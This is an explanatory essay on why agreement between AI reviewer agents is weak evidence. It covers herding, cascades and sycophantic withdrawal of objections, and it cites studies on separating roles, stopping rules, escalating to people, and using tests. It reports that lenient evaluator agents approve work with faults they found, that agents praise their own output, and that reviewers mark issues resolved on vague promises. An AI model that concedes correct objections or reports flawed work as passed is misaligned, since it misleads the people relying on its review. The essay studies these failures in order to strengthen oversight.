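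The second approval therefore carries no information, and neither does a third or a tenth from agents that reason in the same way. Economists call this an information cascade. An objection from the first agent wouldn't start one here, because the second would still object after finding a fault (84%) and approve after finding none (36%). Herding, like sycophancy, weakens approvals as evidence more than it weakens objections in this example. A skeptic agent with a lower threshold, which reported any fault with at least a 30% chance of being real, would avoid the cascade at this point.

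Language models may herd more than this calculation requires. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) based their experiment on Music Lab, a classic study of how popularity shapes people's choices. Large populations of agents recommended unfamiliar songs, and some of them could see how many recommendations each song already had. Visible counts led to extreme and unpredictable results that moved further and further from the songs' own appeal. The agent populations were generally far more susceptible to herding than people, and less able to correct themselves once a cascade had started. The result may not fully apply to a skeptic agent, which has a plan to check, because choosing a song is a matter of taste and a count gives no reasons.

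In the simulated conference run by Xie and colleagues, the second agent rarely dissented even though it had material to check. An area chair agent read a paper and its reviews and made a recommendation. A program chair agent then received the recommendation, the paper and the reviews. When vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. When instructed to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. The program chair may have agreed because it read the same material in the same way, rather than because it deferred. In either case, its agreement added very little independent evidence.

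Groups of agents can converge even when no option is better than another. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which agents repeatedly chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's choices. Most models tended to adopt the more popular option, and small majorities could grow until the whole group agreed. The estimated largest group that could reach consensus was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached it in a group of 1,000. The agents had no memory, arguments or reward, so the experiment shows a tendency to follow the majority but not how far agents would still follow it when given good evidence that it was wrong.

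Adding reviewers may therefore not help if they can read one another's responses. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* reaches this conclusion in a mathematical model where each agent attends to only part of what it receives. When attention is narrow, the effective number of independent opinions stays below a fixed limit no matter how many agents join. Wide attention removes the limit only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections. A chain of reviewers passing along a final report meets neither condition.

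### How much the manager should believe

The value of an agreement reached after five rounds of objections and replies depends on how often the skeptic agent gives up correct objections, even though five rounds can look like a harder test than a single verdict. Under the illustrative rates, the skeptic's approval should raise the manager's belief that the plan is sound from 70% to 76% if the skeptic gives up 60% of its correct objections, and to 86% if it gives up 10%. The skeptic's last message could be the same in both cases, so it may not show the manager which one applies.

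Research on sycophancy toward users gives some reason to expect that readers will trust the skeptic's approval too much, since participants in an earlier experiment trusted the more sycophantic model more. But those participants were talking to the model themselves, and people who read an exchange between two agents might be more critical. Debate experiments like the one by Irving and colleagues test whether a judge reaches the right answer more often, which is a different question, because a judge could become more accurate and still be more confident than the evidence justifies.

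The exchange shows whether the skeptic agent ever objected and what happened before it stopped, which the final verdict does not. Researchers could test whether people use this information by showing them approved plans with either the verdict alone or the whole exchange. In half of the plans, the skeptic agent would have named a real fault and then dropped the objection without a repair. If the exchange raised confidence in the faulty plans as much as in the sound ones, reading it would have made people more trusting but no better at spotting a bad plan.

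## Ways to keep the critique independent

The skeptic agent's approval is better evidence if the skeptic rarely gives up correct objections and doesn't share the design agent's blind spots. A builder can start working on both conditions before the two agents exchange a message.

### Before the agents talk

The easiest step is to save the skeptic agent's first verdict. The agent reads the plan, lists its objections and writes down what would settle each one, such as a completed restore. The program stores the list where later messages can't change it. This adds almost no work because the loop already produces a first critique, and it lets the manager distinguish a plan that never drew an objection from one whose objections the skeptic agent withdrew. However, saving the verdict doesn't make the agent less likely to withdraw its objections.

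The builder can also run the two roles in separate contexts, so that the skeptic agent reads the plan but not the design agent's reasoning. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) describes buddyMe, an open-source framework in which one agent carries out a task and an Evaluator scores the result from 0 to 1. In an early version, the two shared one connection to a model, and the scores were 0.12 too high on average. The paper reports that separating them removed the bias, but not how many tasks were compared. The two agents also ran on different models in the experiments, so a change of model may explain part of the difference.

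Keeping the agents separate is consistent with Bertalanič and Fortuna's finding that small models did better when they revised alone than when they read each other's work. But a skeptic agent has to read the plan, so it can only be partly isolated.

Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, adds a check on whether separate roles produce different criticism. The system, VerifyAgent, compares research hypotheses with published papers. An Advocate looks for evidence in favour of each claim, a Skeptic looks for caveats and contrary results, and neither sees what the other writes. An Arbitrator then labels each claim supported, contested, refuted or unknown.

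Before the Arbitrator decides, a program represents every claim from the Advocate and the Skeptic as a list of numbers and averages the lists for each role. If *u* is a role's average, the program reports a collapse of the roles when

$$\cos(u_{\text{skeptic}},u_{\text{advocate}}) = \frac{u_{\text{skeptic}} \cdot u_{\text{advocate}}}{\lVert u_{\text{skeptic}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{advocate}}\rVert} > 0.85$$

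Both roles then run again, and each sees the other's claims and must not overlap with them. Eze compared the system with an ordinary debate and a single critic on 40 hypotheses.

| Set-up | Similarity of the two roles | Claims left contested |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyAgent | 0.852 | 22.0% |
| Debate with the same prompt structure for both roles | 0.918 | 15.4% |
| A single critic | – | 20.1% |

The single critic contested almost as many claims as VerifyAgent, so a second role and a similarity check may add little. VerifyAgent's average similarity was also just above its own limit, so unless Eze measured it before the second run, some pairs were still too similar. Without a set of correct verdicts, the experiment can't show whether the critics were right to contest those claims.

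The check could even do harm, because such lists of numbers often capture a sentence's topic better than its stance. "The backup restores correctly" and "the backup doesn't restore correctly" would probably get similar numbers, so the check might treat a direct rebuttal as a collapse. The skeptic agent would then have to avoid the subject of the backup in the second run and criticise something else.

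All of VerifyAgent's roles ran on one model, and Eze calls mixed models an important untested alternative. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) tested both setups. Groups of four answered multiple-choice questions, criticised each other's answers and revised their own over four rounds. A group of four different models, with between 3 and 675 billion parameters, improved. Groups of four copies of one model stayed level or got worse, whatever the model's size.

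The mixed and uniform groups are hard to compare because the uniform groups mostly used different models and answered fewer questions. Mixing models also didn't always help, since a mixed group of very small models got worse. The pair closest to the clinic's set-up had one small and one very large model. Its average hardly changed, and both models levelled off after three or four rounds.

Using a different model for the skeptic agent is still sensible, but models from different developers can share many errors, so the builder should measure the overlap first. The clinic would also have to send its plan to a second company or run an open model itself.

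### During the exchange

The wording of the request is easy to change. Pecher asked critics to point out mistakes in the facts or reasoning, without asking whether they agreed. According to the thesis, this wording is meant to bias critics toward finding faults, even if some of those faults are false. The critics also couldn't see each other's critiques from the same round.

Pecher didn't compare this wording with a request for agreement, but two other comparisons suggest that the content of the criticism mattered. When critics supplied irrelevant text, the stronger models barely changed and the weaker ones got worse. Scores stayed nearly constant when models revised alone.

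Pecher also checked the criticism by hand on ten questions, counting a critique as valid if it supported the right answer. About 43% of the critiques were invalid. About 90% of valid critiques preceded a right answer, compared with 53% of invalid ones. Some of that gap must come from easy questions, where critics and answerers are both likely to be right.

The clinic's builder could therefore ask the skeptic to list how the plan could fail on Sunday night and what evidence would rule out each failure, instead of asking "Do you approve this plan?" A skeptic that has to name faults in every round will invent some in a sound plan, much as the code reviewers did when their prompt mentioned a fix. Asking for faults in one call and a verdict on each in another would be safer.

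Hiding the agents' identities, as Choi and colleagues did, removes another reason to defer and adds no model calls. The skeptic agent would still recognise its own objection, so the builder could instead show the objection and the reply side by side, without names or titles, to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the reply meets the objection. This adds one model call per disputed objection. It combines the removal of labels with the side-by-side format that made models less likely to accept a wrong challenge, though neither experiment tested the two together.

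Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, take the opposite approach and give agents more information about their peers. Six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discussed exam questions on which a user had endorsed an answer. Each model saw its peers' verdicts with a label for each peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". One of the scores behind the labels was

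$$\text{stance-change sycophancy} = \frac{\text{cases in which the model then endorses the user's wrong answer}}{\text{cases in which it had chosen a different answer alone}}$$

Sycophancy labels based on the models' behaviour outside any discussion raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. The agents changed their verdicts less often, and the larger Qwen models gained influence over the small Llama models. Random labels did less well, so a general warning about sycophancy can't explain the whole gain.

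However, the user was wrong every time, so an agent that always contradicted the user would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show how much good advice the labels might make agents reject. The agents also never saw their own previous verdicts, which probably made them easier to sway than a skeptic agent that can reread its objection.

When two agents work as a pair, the person reading the approval needs a label such as "This reviewer withdraws 60% of its correct objections" more than either agent does. That label would help the clinic's manager a great deal. If the builder instead warned the skeptic agent that its partner defends every plan, the skeptic agent might also dismiss a true report that a restore was completed.

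ConsensAgent, a system by Pitre and colleagues, rewrites the prompts during a debate based on how the agents interact. It was more accurate than single agents and other debate systems on six reasoning benchmarks with three models. Researchers can use such benchmarks to check whether a new prompt helps because the correct answers are known. The clinic has no answer key for its migration plan, so it would first have to build a test set of plans with known faults. The set should also include plans whose faults the design agent has fixed, because any change that weakens a partner's influence can block corrections as well as errors.

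### When the exchange may end

The loop also needs a stopping rule that doesn't make agreement the easiest way to end the discussion. In buddyMe, a Defender agent represents the side that did the work. It reads the Evaluator's assessment and either accepts it or sends a rebuttal of up to 200 characters, after which the Evaluator scores the work again. The discussion ends when the Defender accepts, when the score changes by no more than 0.05 between rounds, or after 20 rounds. About 70% of discussions ended in acceptance, 25% with a stable score and 5% at the round limit.

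Wang and colleagues take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the first assessments were fair. But a Defender has little reason to contest a generous score, so lenient assessments would end the discussion just as quickly. A stable score also counts as consensus. This lets an Evaluator hold its position without prolonging the discussion, but it doesn't distinguish between rejecting a weak rebuttal and ignoring a good one.

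The discussions that reached the limit were probably not genuine disagreements, though the paper treats them as such. A discussion continues only if the score, which runs from 0 to 1, moves by more than 0.05 each round. Over 20 rounds those moves add up to more than 1, so the Evaluator must have raised the score in some rounds and lowered it in others.

buddyMe has a similar review before work starts, and it shows another way to lose an objection. The Evaluator originally had to give the plan at least 0.8 and also mark it as approved. It often gave 0.8 while withholding approval, so the developers dropped the second condition. They concluded that scores are more reliable than yes-or-no verdicts, although the inconsistency doesn't show which of the two was right. If the Evaluator isn't satisfied after three rounds, the latest plan goes ahead anyway. This happened in one of five test tasks,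 a dashboard whose plan had scored 0.78.

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a stricter rule. Its system, ARA, plans studies that use existing data to estimate the effect of something, such as a medical treatment. A Principal Investigator agent proposes the study and a Reviewer attacks its assumptions. The Reviewer may approve only after at least two full rounds, and only when every issue it has identified is resolved. If any issue remains open, the review continues until it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

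However, the Reviewer itself decides when an issue is resolved. Suppose the clinic adopted this rule. In round one, the skeptic agent objects that nobody has restored the backup. The design agent promises to "ensure that recovery is validated", and the skeptic agent marks the issue as resolved in round two. This satisfies every condition, but nobody has scheduled a restore. The system also keeps only the original task and a limited number of recent messages in the context, so an early objection could be lost from the context in a long review.

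The clinic could close part of this gap by requiring evidence for each resolved issue, either the revised sentence from the plan or a test result. A program can check that the evidence is there, but someone still has to judge whether it answers the objection.

VerifyAgent stops when its conclusions stop changing, whether or not the roles agree. If *m* is the number of claims whose label or confidence changed in a round, the system continues while

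$$\Delta B = \frac{m}{\text{number of claims in the longer of the two lists}} \geq 0.10$$

This approach gives neither agent a reason to concede, and it used 8.3 model calls per run, compared with 19.5 for a fixed three rounds. But 36 of the 40 runs stopped after one round, mainly because the system received an automatic reply that no further information was available. 77.5% of runs ended with more than 30% of the claims unresolved.

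The measure also misses objections that the skeptic agent drops without comment. It compares only claims with identical wording in both lists, as Eze points out, so a dropped claim doesn't count as a change. If the skeptic agent left its objection about the untested backup off its next list, the system could treat the discussion as settled.

### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

The clinic doesn't have to force a verdict on an objection that is still open after the last round. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose using the form of the disagreement to decide what happens next. Five copies of one model, each told to emphasise a different value, decided whether to remove each of 600 online posts. The researchers compared the agents' reasoning and decisions, then checked how much human annotators had disagreed about the same posts, measured on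 a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasoning | Agents' decisions | Posts | Human disagreement | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 118 | 0.351 | Accept and keep the different explanations |
| Similar | Same | 24 | 0.638 | Accept |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 | Seek more context |
| Similar | Different | 76 | 0.782 | Ask a person |

The two kinds of disagreement barely differ in how much they divided people. The contrast between the top two rows is more useful. People mostly agreed about the posts when agents had agreed for different reasons, but often didn't when agents had agreed for similar reasons. There were only 24 posts in the latter group, but automatically accepting decisions that agents reach for similar reasons looks risky.

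Asking a person can also create a lot of work. Wawer and Chudziak used the categories to flag posts that strongly divided people. They caught 85% of those posts, but only 40% of the posts they flagged had strongly divided people, compared with 33% for random flagging. These figures imply that they flagged about 70% of all posts.

Content moderation depends on values more than a database migration does, but the distinction between disagreements about facts and disagreements about values applies to both. If the agents disagree about whether anyone has restored the backup, someone should check. If they agree that nobody has but disagree about whether the clinic can accept that risk for a weekend, the manager should decide.

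### A skeptical evaluator that uses the application

The closest example to the clinic's pair comes from software development. In a March 2026 post, an Anthropic engineer describes a system that uses the company's Claude models to build whole applications. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator looks for faults.

The engineer separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. Separation alone didn't solve the problem, since the evaluator was still generous toward text and code written by a language model. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

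The first experiments were on web page design, where no test can prove a page good. The engineer wrote criteria for coherence, originality, craft and usability, and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its judgement closer to the engineer's. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, explored it and wrote a critique, and the generator then revised the page or started again. Each run took 5 to 15 iterations and up to four hours. The scores generally rose, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of the run to the last one.

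For complete applications, the generator and the evaluator agreed before each stage on what the finished work had to do and how to test it. The agreement for one stage, which covered a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and checked its database and the connections between its parts. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

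Early versions of the evaluator were lenient. The evaluator would find a real problem, talk itself into thinking it wasn't serious, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. According to the post, this leniency arose in the evaluator's own reasoning, before the generator replied, so it resembles second thoughts more than sycophancy toward a partner, and hiding the generator's identity wouldn't have helped.

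The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements the engineer disagreed with, and changed the prompt to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed small layout faults, some awkward interactions and bugs in features it hadn't explored.

The engineer compared the full system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, though a wall in one level was too high to jump. The full system cost more than 20 times as much to run.

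When the newer Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the separate stages and had the evaluator test the program only after the generator had finished building it. A run that built a music editor took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button switched on without recording anything. According to the post, the generator could now handle many tasks without an evaluator, but an evaluator was still useful for harder ones.

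This is a company's account of its own product, written by the engineer who built the system, and it contains no experiment on the evaluator alone. The single agent had neither the planner nor the agreed criteria, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from criticism. Still, the case shows that a builder can correct a lenient skeptic agent by comparing its judgements with a person's, provided that person knows what a good result looks like.

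### What a test adds to an argument

A design agent can write a persuasive defence of a plan whether or not the plan works, so the defence is weak evidence about the plan. A test is better evidence because its outcome depends on the plan itself. For example, the generator couldn't have argued away the fault in the record button, because anyone could press the button and see it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the clinic's backup won't restore, and the design agent would promise a ten-minute recovery 90% of the time in either case. Its promise leaves the chance at 30%. Now suppose a test restore appears to succeed with 95% of good backups and 2% of bad ones, perhaps because the staff check only some of the records. After a success, the chance of a bad backup is

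$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.02}{0.30 \times 0.02 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 0.9\%$$

A test also helps when both agents have the same blind spot. Two agents that run on the same model may both overlook a table missing from a backup, but a test restore will fail without it.

A study of cause and effect is harder to test, because nobody knows the true effect in the real data. Girshovitz and colleagues therefore have ARA generate artificial data with a known effect. It also generates up to three datasets designed to break an assumption of the study. For example, a study might compare hospitals that adopted a treatment with hospitals that didn't, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. In one artificial dataset, the two groups would have followed different trends anyway, and the analysis program has to report the problem. The agents that write the program can't see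 the true values.

The researchers compared ARA with a single program written by Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 published studies, using an explicit and a vague version of each question. They focused on the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data.

| | ARA, explicit | Single program, explicit | ARA, vague | Single program, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval on the wrong side of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
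| No interval | 11 | 7 | 13 | 5 |
| Average cost | $12.83 | $0.15 | $11.94 | $0.14 |

One reversed result in 33 is too few to show that ARA is safer. ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones for explicit questions and further away for vague ones. It left more questions without an interval, in some cases because the program crashed and in others because ARA reported that the data couldn't support a causal conclusion. Such a refusal can be right, but a model wrote those reports too, and the researchers say experts need to review them.

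Agents also choose which assumptions to break, so the artificial data can't expose a problem that none of them thought of. If a program still fails after 12 attempts, ARA returns the last version without approval. The clinic should make sure its final report doesn't present such a version as having passed review.

Running an agent's work doesn't test everything about it. buddyMe runs Python programs for up to 30 seconds and records their output and errors, but for web pages it checks only the structure. Its main example was a travel guide to Beijing, and a guide with the wrong opening hours could pass that check. Anthropic's evaluator couldn't hear, so it was of limited use in judging the music editor's sound.

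Likewise, a rehearsal on Thursday can show whether the backup restores and how long it takes, but not how the new database will cope with a full waiting room on Monday morning. For that, the clinic would need a separate load test or would still have to rely on the agents' arguments.
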